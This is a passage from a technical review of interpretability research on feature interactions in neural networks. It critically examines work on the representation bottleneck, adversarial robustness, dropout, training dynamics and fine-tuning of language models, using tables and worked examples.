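With 12 features, F at m = 5 is 3% of its value at m = 0, and F at m = 10 is 9% of that value. The theorem therefore predicts that networks learn interactions slowly in middle-sized contexts.

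The predicted curves match the measured profiles on ImageNet only after Deng and colleagues replace n with a smaller number, which they justify by saying that the information in a network's features is redundant. With the actual 256 patches, F falls to 6% of its initial value at m = 1 and is only 0.4% at m = 254.

*Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* generalizes this objection. For 100 or more features, F is close to zero except when the context is nearly empty, which would mean that networks fail to learn interactions in large contexts as well as middle-sized ones. Yet networks do well at predicting how proteins bind, a task the paper says requires such interactions. The paper also rejects the assumption that the gradients have the same distribution at every context size.

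### Would a function with no structure show the same dip?

The cancellation in the theorem doesn't depend on training, because I⁽ᵐ⁾ is itself an average over contexts. Suppose a function's outputs on all masked inputs are independent random numbers with variance σ². A second difference combines four of them and has variance 4σ². No two contexts of the same size share an output for a given pair, so

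variance of I⁽ᵐ⁾ = 4σ² / C(n − 2, m)

The table applies this formula to 12 features. It is a calculation for an idealized function, not a published measurement.

| Context size m | Number of contexts | Typical size of I⁽ᵐ⁾, relative to m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 32% |
| 2 | 45 | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 6% |
| 8 | 45 | 15% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |

A function with no structure therefore has a deep dip in the middle, although its individual second differences are as large there as at the ends. A dip alone doesn't show that a network has failed to learn anything.

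This calculation applies most directly to the tabular networks, whose inputs are this small. For images, Deng and colleagues averaged over 100 sampled contexts at each of the 11 sizes from 5% to 95%, while the smallest and largest sizes have only one context each. A random function's measured strength would instead be about the same at all 11 sizes, roughly 10% of its value at the smallest and largest sizes. So the number of contexts can't explain why the image networks had stronger interactions at 5% than at 50%.

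This might be because middle-sized contexts vary more. Two random contexts of 13 patches, out of 254, differ in about 25 patches on average, as do two contexts of 241. Two contexts of 127 patches differ in 127 on average. If a network gives similar outputs for similar masked images, its second differences will be more alike across small contexts, or across large ones, than across middle-sized ones. Averaging would then cancel more of them for middle-sized contexts, even with the same number of contexts.

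To test this, one could average the absolute values of the individual second differences, without first averaging over contexts. If this average is also small when half the image is visible, the network really combines patches less at that point. If it isn't, the interactions exist but vary between contexts.

Deng and colleagues report indirect evidence from a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. They measured the gradients of individual second differences for the network's first layer. Along the direction in which these gradients varied most, the standard deviation was 0.10 when 5% of the patches were visible, 0.17 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. After 40 passes through the training data, the values were 0.40, 0.87 and 1.55. Neither set of values dips in the middle, which suggests that averaging produces much of the dip in the profiles. However, the second differences themselves could behave differently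 from their gradients.

The graph-network paper measured an untrained ResNet, with random parameters, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that interactions were already much weaker in middle-sized contexts. Training changed this profile little. The theorem concerns how much each training step changes the interactions, so it can't explain a dip that exists before the first step.

The paper instead attributes the early dip to locality, because each convolution in a ResNet combines only nearby pixels. But MLP-Mixer, an image network whose layers connect all patches, had a similar profile before training and a smoother one afterwards. Many vision transformers also connect distant patches directly. Locality may contribute to the dip in a ResNet, but something else must produce it in these other networks. Cancellation between varied contexts is a plausible cause.

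### Can training remove the dip?

The best reply to the averaging objection is that averaging doesn't necessarily produce a dip. If two patches have the same second difference in every context, their average is just as large in the middle as at the ends. Deng and colleagues showed that adding a term to the training objective can make networks learn more consistent interactions of this kind.

The term uses two random sets of patches, a smaller set S₁ inside a larger set S₂, which contain fractions r₁ and r₂ of the image. It is based on the average of

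v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁)

The factor r₂/r₁ removes the effects that patches have individually. In an additive network whose output is 0 for a fully masked image, keeping 70% of the patches gives 70% of the full output on average, and keeping 30% gives 30%. The difference is then 0.7 − (0.7/0.3) · 0.3 = 0, so only interactions can make it nonzero.

In "not very good", the average output is 0.5 whether two words are kept or one. The average second difference for the three pairs, with the other word masked, is therefore 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = −0.5, and their sum is −1.5.

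One version of the term trains the network to classify the image from this difference alone, which strengthens the interactions that produce it. The other weakens those interactions by training the network to make the difference useless for classification. In principle, both versions affect all context sizes below r₂, with the greatest weight near r₁, but they mainly changed the sizes between r₁ and r₂. In an AlexNet trained with the strengthening version for context sizes between 30% and 70%, the relative strength of interactions in that range rose clearly.

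They then trained networks that relied mainly on small, middle-sized or large contexts and compared their accuracy, in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.52 | 90.50 | 90.61 | 56.00 | 56.16 | 52.56 |
| Small contexts | 86.97 | 89.99 | 89.74 | 58.68 | 55.60 | 55.04 |
| Middle contexts | 86.65 | 90.29 | 90.03 | 53.88 | 55.84 | 53.36 |
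| Large contexts | 88.68 | 90.84 | 90.79 | 56.12 | 55.36 | 53.28 |

No type of network was consistently much more accurate, although the difference reached 4.8 points for AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet. Networks can therefore learn strong average interactions in middle-sized contexts, but these bring no clear gain in accuracy, which makes the name "bottleneck" misleading.

The added term also trains the network on masked images, which an ordinary classifier never sees. Its success suggests that the dip may also occur because a normally trained network responds erratically to images with half their patches greyed out. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) similarly hypothesizes that pretraining on images with missing parts helps models learn interactions in middle-sized contexts. Architecture may matter too. *MogaNet* (2022) reports that its convolutional network, which uses gates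 to control how it combines information from different parts of an image, has stronger interactions in middle-sized contexts than earlier designs.

### Networks without a dip

Graph neural networks process objects such as molecules, with atoms as features. The graph-network paper measured interactions in two such networks, EGNN, which connects each atom to its nearest neighbours, and Molformer, which connects all atoms. On QM8, a dataset of small molecules, interactions before training were strongest in small contexts. After training, EGNN's interactions were strongest when the context and the pair of atoms together made up 50% to 80% of the molecule. Molformer's interactions strengthened most between 40% and 60%.

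Molecules contain functional groups, clusters of atoms that determine many chemical properties. The network's design also matters, because EGNN's interactions tended to be strongest at sizes near eight, its number of neighbours per atom. On simulations of interacting particles, EGNN's interactions were strongest between 70% and 90%.

These peaks are evidence against both simple explanations of the dip. Averaging doesn't always produce a dip, and networks can learn interactions in middle-sized contexts through ordinary training. However, the researchers deleted atoms and their connections instead of replacing them with an average value, so the difference from image networks could also come from the masking method.

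### A test of object structure

Deng and colleagues also asked whether interactions in large contexts represent the structure of whole objects. They masked the same number of patches either at random across the image, which breaks up an object, or around the image's edge, which leaves the centre intact. They took the gap between a network's accuracy on the two kinds of image as a measure of how much it relies on structure.

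Networks that relied on large contexts had a much larger gap than normally trained ones, while those that relied on small contexts had almost none on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the small-context networks were more accurate with random masking, perhaps because scattered patches contain more varied information than neighbouring ones. The gap for the large-context networks remained when the researchers left an intact region at a random position, so it is not fully explained by the object often being in the centre of the photograph.

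However, the training makes some of these results almost inevitable. The researchers trained the networks meant to rely on large contexts so that random halves of an image would be useless for classification. These networks should do badly on randomly masked images whether or not they have learned anything about objects. The small-context networks were instead encouraged to favour the same classes with 70% of the patches visible as with the whole image, which should make them robust to random masking.

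A more convincing test would keep every patch visible but rearrange them. This would disrupt the object's structure without using masked images like those the networks were trained on.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to make a network misclassify it. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* found that these perturbations mainly change interactions in large contexts.

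The study tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, including three sizes of ResNet. Each had a normal version and an adversarially trained one, which had learned from perturbed images. The attack, projected gradient descent, changed the pixels in many small steps, by up to 32/255 of the brightness range in total. The researchers adjusted the attacks to be about equally strong, so that an untargeted attack lowered the raw score of the correct class by about 8. They then compared the average I⁽ᵐ⁾ on the original and perturbed images, using the log of the correct class's probability as the output.

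In the normal ResNet-18, the attacks changed interactions little when fewer than half of the other patches were visible. When 95% were visible, the attacks lowered the average interaction from 0.01 to −0.059. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet and also found that the attacks mainly affected interactions in large contexts.

Some of this follows from masking, because hiding a patch also hides its perturbation, so a context with fewer visible patches contains less of the attack. The study makes a similar argument with a proof, but for an entropy-based value function rather than the one in its experiments.

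The output scale can also produce this pattern. Suppose a network's log-odds are additive. Two patches add 1 each, the other patches add 6, and the log-odds are 0 when everything is masked. An attack on the other patches lowers their total effect from 6 to −2. The second difference of the two patches in log-odds is always 0, so they don't interact on that scale. In log probability, the attack changes the second difference from −0.001 to −0.19 when all the other patches are visible, and leaves it at −0.19 when they are masked. The attack therefore appears to change an interaction in large contexts if we measure it in log probability.

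Scale isn't the whole explanation. In this example, the same interaction would also fall for the class that the attacker wants the network to choose, but the study found that interactions for that class rose sharply in large contexts. Repeating the measurement in log-odds would show how much of the original result is due to scale.

The researchers also removed random pixels from adversarial images that the networks had misclassified, reasoning that this mainly destroys interactions in large contexts. Removing 30% of the pixels restored the correct class for 44% of the images with ResNet-18, 52% with ResNet-50 and 56% with DenseNet-161. Masking a single square a quarter the size of the image restored it for only 7% to 11%. But they filled each missing pixel with the average of its surroundings, which smooths out the perturbation and could by itself have restored the correct class.

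Attacks changed interactions in small and middle-sized contexts more in the adversarially trained networks than in normal ones. The adversarially trained networks also had more consistent interactions, especially in small contexts. The study measured consistency by dividing the absolute value of a pair's average second difference by the average absolute value of its second differences. This ratio is 1 if the second differences all have the same sign and near 0 if they cancel. It could also help settle the dispute over the dip, because dividing the average interaction by it gives the typical size of the second differences before they cancel.

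If attacks mainly work through large contexts, networks that rely on those contexts should be easier to fool. Deng and colleagues tested this on tabular data, using networks with five and eight layers. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack, in percent. The census data describe people's incomes, and the television data come from news channels that include commercials.

| Network | Normal | Small contexts | Middle contexts | Large contexts |
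|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, five layers | 38.22 | 42.40 | 15.93 | 7.31 |
| Census, eight layers | 39.33 | 44.65 | 18.10 | 2.02 |
| Television, five layers | 27.01 | 29.76 | 23.70 | 22.00 |
| Television, eight layers | 25.92 | 28.86 | 22.55 | 20.58 |

The order is the same in all four rows, and the differences on the census data are large. But these inputs have only 12 and 10 features, so the results may not carry over to images. A network that was already less accurate would also do worse under attack, so the comparison also needs the accuracies without an attack. Deng and colleagues add that context size doesn't fully determine robustness, since adversarial training can make interactions more robust too.

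### Image patches and caption words

CLIP's features include both image patches and words. The model converts the image and the caption separately into vectors and compares them, which makes interactions between patches and words almost unavoidable. Suppose each visible patch added a vector aᵢ to the image's vector, each word added bⱼ to the caption's, and the score was the dot product a · b of the two vectors. The second difference of a patch and a word would then be aᵢ · bⱼ in every context, although patches wouldn't interact with each other. The real model also contains nonlinear layers, which allow interactions within the image and within the caption.

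Single-feature scores can't show which patch the model has matched to which word. In an invented example, the features are a dog patch, a cat patch and the words "dog" and "cat". One model adds 1 to its output if the dog patch and "dog" are both present, and 1 if the cat patch and "cat" are. A second model does the same for the wrong pairs, the dog patch with "cat" and the cat patch with "dog". All four features have a Shapley value of ½ in both models.

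The best additive surrogate is also the same for the two models, but their interactions differ. The dog patch and "dog" have a second difference of 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

Thies and colleagues make this point about SigLIP-2, a more recent model of the same type. In their example, they use 2,048 model calls to estimate interactions between parts of an image and its caption. The example illustrates that these interactions can reveal information that single-feature values miss, but it doesn't show how often SigLIP-2 matches words to the right parts of images.

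Larger measurements don't isolate these matches between patches and words. The gains in R² that Butler and colleagues found for CLIP also include interactions between two patches and between two words. Thies and colleagues' tests on CLIP check whether a method finds influential patches and words, not whether it pairs them correctly. One could check the pairs by replacing "dog" in the caption with an unrelated word. If the model does match "dog" to the dog patch, that patch's contribution should fall much more than the cat patch's.

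## How do interactions change as a network is trained?

Dropout, a common training technique, directly interferes with interactions. At each training step, it sets a random selection of a layer's units (the numbers the layer computes) to zero. All the units stay on when the network is in use. Engineers use dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

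### Why dropout should weaken interactions

A group of units can have a joint effect only when all of them are present. If dropout keeps each unit with probability ½, a pair stays intact 25% of the time and a group of five about 3% of the time.

In their dropout paper, Zhang and colleagues apply this to the average interaction of two units in a context of s others. That average adds up the Harsanyi interactions of all groups made up of the two units and some of the context units. If dropout leaves r of the s context units, a fraction C(r, q)/C(s, q) of the groups that include q context units remains. When five of ten context units are left, the fraction is 50% for q = 1, 22% for q = 2 and 0.4% for q = 5.

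The total shrinks only if most of these effects have the same sign, which the paper assumes. The phrase "not very good", with its words treated as units, shows how dropping a unit can weaken one interaction and strengthen another. "Not" and "good" have a second difference of −3 when "very" is kept, and dropping "very" half the time weakens the average to −2.75. But "very" and "good" have a second difference of 0.5 when "not" is kept, and dropping "not" half the time raises the average to 0.75.

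The argument also applies only to the network with units missing. Training could in principle strengthen the remaining interactions to compensate, so trained networks give better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and measured the average absolute Shapley interaction index between units just before the dropout layer. Strength is in units of 10⁻⁷, relative to the range of the network's scores, and accuracy is in percent.

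| Dropout rate | AlexNet, strength | AlexNet, accuracy | VGG-11, strength | VGG-11, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.73 | 66.2 | 9.26 | 61.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.90 | 67.1 | 9.21 | 61.7 |
| 0.3 | 8.77 | 66.6 | 9.15 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.39 | 67.5 | 8.01 | 60.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.24 | 66.1 | 6.17 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.93 | 57.0 | 2.69 | 28.5 |

Interactions weakened at every step in both networks, as predicted. But AlexNet's accuracy rose by at most 1.3 points, and VGG-11's fell at every rate, so weaker interactions don't guarantee better generalization.

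### Penalising interactions directly

Zhang and colleagues also added a penalty for interactions to the training objective, weighted by λ. Computing the index for every pair of units at every step would take too long, so they drew two separate sets of units, each 5% of the layer, treated each set as one player, and penalised the square of the second difference in a random context. Even so, training took about twice as long as with dropout.

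The table shows test accuracy (%) with neither method, with a dropout rate of 0.5, and with the best-performing penalty weight. The CelebA task was to classify gender from photographs of faces. The researchers used only 10% of the training images for the first two datasets and 1% for CelebA, to make overfitting more likely.

| Dataset and network | Neither | Dropout | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
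| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 66.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 42.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-19 | 37.6 | 32.6 | 45.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 52.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| CelebA, VGG-13 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
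| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 93.1 |

Picking the best weight by test accuracy favours the penalty, but that can't explain the whole gain, because 37 of the 38 penalised networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet beat the corresponding network without either method. Adding the penalty is an intervention, so this result is better evidence than a correlation that something about the penalty helps. However, the penalty also trains the network to respond in an orderly way when most of its units are masked, which might help for other reasons.

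The penalty is compatible with batch normalization, but it is less clear whether it improves accuracy there. Batch normalization rescales each unit using its mean and variance over a batch of examples. Dropout changes that variance during training but not when the network is used, so the two often work badly together. The penalty avoids this conflict because the researchers computed it in a separate pass that left the normalization unchanged. They tested both methods on Tiny-ImageNet, using networks with batch normalization added. Dropout lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 35.2% in VGG-16 and from 47.8% to 38.2% in VGG-19. With the best penalties, the networks reached 47.0% and 48.6%, but only four of the ten penalised networks beat the unpenalised ones.

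On film reviews, a penalty cut the average interaction between units in BERT by more than 99%, and accuracy rose from 76.3% to 78.0%. BERT may still have combined words, because each word's vector has hundreds of units, and many tiny interactions between the units of two words could add up to a large one.

### Do small groups generalize better?

If overfitting relies on interactions, they should be stronger on examples that a network can only memorise. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving 5% of the training images random wrong labels and training until the network fitted nearly all of them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, interactions were 68% stronger for the mislabelled images than for the others. The difference was 12% on Tiny-ImageNet and 81% on CelebA.

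Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, argue that the size of the interacting group matters. They averaged each group's Harsanyi interaction separately over the training and test images of a class, then compared the two sets of averages with a Jaccard similarity. To calculate it, they took the average with the smaller magnitude for each group, added these magnitudes together, and divided by the sum of the larger ones. Positive and negative effects count separately, so a group whose effect changes sign adds nothing to the numerator. For example, if one pair averages 2 in training and 1 in testing, and another averages −1 in both, the similarity is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.67.

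In image classifiers trained on MNIST and in networks trained on two tabular datasets, similarity was usually higher for small groups than for large ones. The study plots these results as curves but does not give the values.

Noisy estimates can also produce a low similarity. If both sets of averages were independent, normally distributed noise around zero, the similarity would be about 0.17 even without overfitting. Noise is a particular concern for large groups because their Harsanyi interactions combine more outputs. Comparing two halves of the training set would show how much noise alone lowers the similarity.

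Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor generalization of large groups to this kind of sensitivity. For example, an interaction might be a product of k features, each scaled to be 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each feature, the product still averages 1, but its variance is 1.25ᵏ − 1, which is 0.56 for two features and 8.3 for ten. In trained networks, the variance of interactions under random noise also grew roughly exponentially with group size.

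More wrong labels also strengthened the interactions of large groups. The researchers trained three types of classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 0% to 30% of the labels wrong. Because they set this percentage themselves, the labels must have caused the difference. A network usually can't predict a wrong label from parts that many images share, so it needs a more specific combination of parts to memorise the label. But this doesn't show that large groups are harmful on correctly labelled images, where some categories may depend on many parts.

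### Learning large groups through smaller ones

Zhou and colleagues also followed a single interaction as a small network learned it. The input had ten features, and the target was 1 when all the features in a chosen group were present and 0 otherwise. The network learned small groups directly. For large groups, it first learned interactions among fewer features, then learned larger ones and gradually removed the smaller ones.

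The smaller interactions let the network reduce its error before it has learned the full group, so they are useful approximations, even though the researchers call them mistaken. The experiment can't show that learning them first harms generalization, because the network trained on all 1,024 possible inputs, leaving no new ones to test.

In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a theory of why networks learn interactions within small groups of features first. They model training as a regression onto the finished network's interactions, with noise disturbing each one. The noise variance for a group of k features is 2ᵏσ², so it doubles with each added feature, and σ² falls as training proceeds.

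A simplified version with only one group shows the effect. The group's features are all present in 1/2ᵏ of the masked inputs, and the regression minimises the expected squared error. The best estimate is then the final strength of the interaction multiplied by

1 / (1 + 4ᵏσ²)

When σ² = 0.01, the interaction between two features has 86% of its final strength, while an interaction among five features has only 9%. When σ² falls to 0.0001, the five-feature interaction reaches 91%.

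Ren and colleagues found that the theory matched how interaction strength was distributed over group sizes in real networks. However, they took the final interactions from the trained network and chose σ² at each point in training to give the best match. The theory therefore describes the order in which interactions appear but doesn't predict when. Much of that order follows from the assumption that noise doubles with each extra feature.

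### Two phases of training

The theory was meant to explain a pattern that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had reported a few months earlier in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*. They trained image classifiers, two small versions of BERT and a network for three-dimensional shapes on six datasets, for 512 passes through the training data. For each input, they sampled ten features and measured AND and OR interactions at different points in training. For images, the features were patches of an early layer's output rather than of the image itself.

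Before training, most of the interaction strength was in medium-sized groups of features. In the first phase of training, interactions in medium and large groups weakened while those in small groups strengthened, until almost only those in the smallest groups were left. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions among more and more features.

The initial bulge may come mostly from the number of groups at each size, because medium-sized groups are the most numerous and the study added up the strengths at each size instead of averaging them. The paper's proof assumes that all groups have random interactions of the same typical strength, which gives exactly this shape. Training then has to remove these random effects, which are unrelated to the task.

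The researchers defined the start of the second phase as the point where the gap between training loss and test loss began to grow. Loss measures the network's error, and a growing gap is a standard sign of overfitting, so the second phase coincided with this sign partly by definition. The more informative result is that most networks had lost nearly all their larger interactions just before the gap began to grow.

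Test accuracy also kept rising in the second phase. Zhang and colleagues accept that networks learn useful and overfitted interactions at the same time, so the return of larger groups is not by itself a reason to stop training.

In another test, they gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training images. The networks used much larger groups for these images than for correctly labelled ones. This supports the link between large groups and memorisation, though the test has the same limitation as the earlier experiments on wrong labels.

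### Fine-tuning language models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on example prompts and the desired responses. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches large models much or mainly makes them overfit. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines this question by tracking interactions between words during fine-tuning. The experiments used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

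| Dataset | Examples | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | About 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with emotions | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B |
| Unilaw-R1-Data | Legal questions and answers | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Databricks-Dolly-15k | About 15,000 instructions with responses written by people | Gemma-3-4B |

At each point in training, they sorted the salient AND and OR interactions into three types:

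- *Removed* interactions were salient before fine-tuning but no longer are.
- *Preserved* interactions have been salient at every measurement so far.
- *New* interactions are salient now but not preserved, so this includes any that disappeared and came back.

The sorting depends on the threshold for salience. With a threshold of 0.1, an interaction that weakens from 0.11 to 0.09 counts as removed, although it has hardly changed.

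Most removals happened within roughly the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions mostly involved large groups, and their positive and negative effects almost completely cancelled. The preserved interactions mostly involved small groups, and their effects cancelled less. Few new interactions appeared in this early stage, but many appeared later, mostly among large groups, and their effects again largely cancelled.

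Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, and that training beyond this short stage mostly adds overfitted interactions. But cancellation is weak evidence of noise, because interactions also cancel when a network handles negation correctly.

They also predicted the correct next word from each type of interaction separately, and the preserved interactions gave a lower test loss than the removed ones. This partly repeats the result about cancellation. If a set of interactions sums to zero, the log-odds are 0, the predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is 0.69, whatever the individual interactions represent. Any set with a positive sum for the correct word has a lower loss.

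### What "generalizable" means here

In the fine-tuning study, an interaction counts as generalizable if another model fine-tuned on the same data has a salient interaction of the same type and sign among the same words. By this measure, more than half of the preserved interaction strength was generalizable in most cases, and almost none of the removed strength was.

But an interaction that two models share may still fail on new data, because both can learn the same misleading pattern from the same examples. One model can also learn a useful pattern that the other misses. Large groups of input features are less likely to match by chance. For the legal data, the two models compared were both from the Qwen2.5 family, so they may agree more than unrelated models would. Gemma had no comparison model.

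No interaction can be new before fine-tuning starts, so the researchers set the starting values of generalizability and lack of cancellation for new interactions to 100%. A fall from these starting values is therefore not a measured change.

The researchers measured interactions only among a sample of words from each prompt, arguing that fewer than ten pieces of text are often enough to explain a prediction. They analysed only the first token of each response, which may be most of the answer when the task is to name an emotion but is a small part of a written reply to an instruction in Dolly.

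### Does the later stage cause overfitting?

Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the later interactions and the gap between training and test loss, but give no coefficient. Two quantities that both grow during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. A better test would be to penalise the later interactions during fine-tuning, as the dropout paper did for image classifiers, and check whether the gap stops growing.

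The length of training also matters. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps used 64,000, which is more than one pass through GoEmotions and about four through Dolly. The full runs went through the same examples 30 times, so overfitting is unsurprising. It doesn't justify the paper's suggestion that a larger set of new examples would be of little use.

The paper also proposes using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The usual method, stopping when the loss on held-out examples stops improving, takes much less computation. Interactions would be worth the extra computation if they showed earlier that fine-tuning should stop, or if they led to a better final model. Comparing the two stopping rules on the same runs would test this.

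Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is the corresponding author of all five papers, from the dropout study to the one on fine-tuning. The two-phase and fine-tuning studies also share much of their method, including the search for the sparsest AND and OR interactions among a few sampled features, so their agreement is not independent replication. Another research team using a different method, such as ProxySPEX on whole prompts, could check whether interactions among large groups of features still fade and return when the measurement includes all the words.

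## Do strong interactions amount to concepts the network has learned?

Quanshi Zhang's group and its collaborators often call salient interactions "concepts" or "inference patterns". They claim that a trained network's output for an input, and for every masked version of it, is approximately the sum of a small number of interactions. For example, ten words form 1,023 non-empty groups. If the interactions of about 50 groups account for the outputs on all 1,024 masked inputs, those groups might be what the network has learned to detect.

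Since the matching property holds for any function, the claim that strong interactions are concepts the network has learned has to rest on evidence that a few interactions are enough to match the network's output, and that the same ones recur in other inputs and other networks.

### A theorem about sparsity

Ren and colleagues prove a limit on the number of salient interactions. Let ū(m) be the average output over all masked inputs that keep exactly m features, minus the output with everything masked. The proof makes three assumptions:

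- *Limited group size.* Groups of more than M features have no interaction, where M is less than the number of features n.
- *Rising average.* ū(m) never falls as m grows, so the network is on average more confident when it sees more of the input.
- *Gradual decline.* Masking doesn't destroy confidence too quickly. If m′ is smaller than m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m) for some positive number p. With p = 1, halving the number of visible features can at most halve ū.

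The proof works with A(k), the sum of the interactions of all groups of k features. A random masked input that keeps m features contains a given group of k with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

ū(m) = Σ ( C(m, k) / C(n, k) ) · A(k)

where the sum runs over all group sizes. Limiting how ū changes therefore limits each A(k), which can grow only about as fast as nᵖ.

To turn a limit on the sum into a limit on the count, we need to know how much the positive and negative interactions cancel. Let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the same interactions. Each salient interaction adds at least the threshold τ to the sum of absolute values, so the number of salient groups of size k is at most

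|A(k)| / ( τ · |η(k)| )

For 100 words and p = 1.2, nᵖ is about 250, while there are about 75 million possible groups of five words. The limit multiplies nᵖ by constant factors, but it can still be far below the number of possible groups.

Ren and colleagues checked the theorem on three language models with 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They used ten words from each sentence as features and counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. The values of p ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5.

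| Model | Sentences with a rising average | Salient interactions in those sentences | Salient interactions in the others | Upper bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The counts are averages and vary a lot between sentences. They amount to 3% to 8% of the possible groups, while the theorem would allow 18% to 29%, so the theorem explains only part of the sparsity. Interactions are also fairly sparse in sentences that violate the assumption of a rising average, such as "Not very good". Its averages are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for one, two and three words, and they don't rise steadily from 0 even if we measure the log-odds of a negative review instead.

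The theorem's main weakness is that interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose each of ten features adds 1 to the output. For each group size from two to nine, half of the groups have an interaction of +1 and half have −1, with one group left at zero if the number of groups is odd. The interactions cancel in every average, so ū(m) = m, and all three assumptions hold with M = 9 and p = 1, even though 1,020 of the 1,023 interactions are equally strong.

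Ren and colleagues acknowledge that cancellation raises the bound, but argue that the bound is still useful unless η is extremely small. If 60% of the interaction strength cancels, the bound is only 2.5 times as high as without cancellation. But the fine-tuning study reported almost complete cancellation for many large groups, and the theorem guarantees little for those groups.

### Do the same interactions recur?

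Ren and colleagues also argue that sparse interactions must recur across inputs, because a network would otherwise need an enormous number of patterns. But their theorem limits only the number per input, so recurrence has to be shown separately. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) looked for recurrence in networks trained on tables, images and point clouds (three-dimensional objects represented by points). For point clouds of motorbikes, the features were eight to ten labelled parts, such as the light and the front wheel.

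| Test | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Interactions at least 5% as strong as the strongest | About 20 to 80 per input |
| Transfer between inputs | Share of an input's salient interactions that are on a list of the most common ones in its class | Usually more than 60% to 80%, with a list of 30 to 100 |
| Transfer between networks | Share of one network's salient interactions that are also salient in another | 50% to 95% |
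| Discrimination | Share of inputs on which an interaction has its more common sign | Usually above 80% on average |

The two networks in each transfer test had the same task but different starting parameters or designs. The overlap rose as Li and Zhang raised the first network's threshold from 5% to 30% of its strongest interaction. Random sets of groups of the same size overlapped by less than 5%.

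That comparison probably makes the overlap look more impressive than it is, because random sets consist mostly of medium-sized groups. Suppose two networks each have 30 salient interactions, all of them single features or pairs. Ten features form only 55 such groups, so the networks would share about 55% of their salient interactions by chance. Random sets with the same mix of group sizes would be a better baseline.

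Li and Zhang tested discrimination by checking whether an interaction consistently raises or lowers the score for a class. They used only inputs from that class, so the test doesn't compare classes. An interaction that raises the score equally for every input would pass, although it wouldn't help the network tell classes apart. The measure also can't fall below 50%, and an interaction that is salient in only one input automatically scores 100%. Li and Zhang reduce this last problem by giving more weight to common interactions.

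Their most convincing evidence comes from networks in which the pattern broke down. They trained networks to predict indoor location from wifi signal strength, and gave some of the training examples random labels. With enough random labels, interactions transferred less between inputs and had less consistent signs. Adding noise to the inputs had a similar effect. The interactions in these networks still add up exactly to the outputs, so an exact match doesn't guarantee that interactions will transfer or have consistent signs.

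In a third experiment, Li and Zhang coloured every bird blue and every background red, and the networks had to tell the two apart. Groups of several patches then accounted for little of the interaction strength, presumably because colour alone was enough. So the interactions do depend on what the task requires the network to learn.

### Other sparse descriptions of the same outputs

Even if a short list of interactions recurs, a different short list might describe the outputs just as well, partly because researchers choose the split between AND and OR interactions to make the list short. With ten words, there are 2,046 AND and OR interactions to fit 1,023 outputs, measured relative to the fully masked input. There is always a solution that minimises the sum of the interactions' absolute values with at most 1,023 of them nonzero. Half of the interactions can therefore be zero even if the outputs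 are random, so only sparsity beyond this is evidence about the network. Repeating the fit on shuffled outputs would show how much of the measured sparsity comes from the fitting.

The type of interaction matters too. The table shows the number of nonzero terms, excluding the constant, in three simple functions of ten features. The Fourier coefficients are the ones SPEX searches for.

| The output is 1 if | AND interactions only | OR interactions only | Fourier coefficients |
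|---|---|---|---|
| all ten features are present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| at least one feature is present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| an odd number of features are present | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

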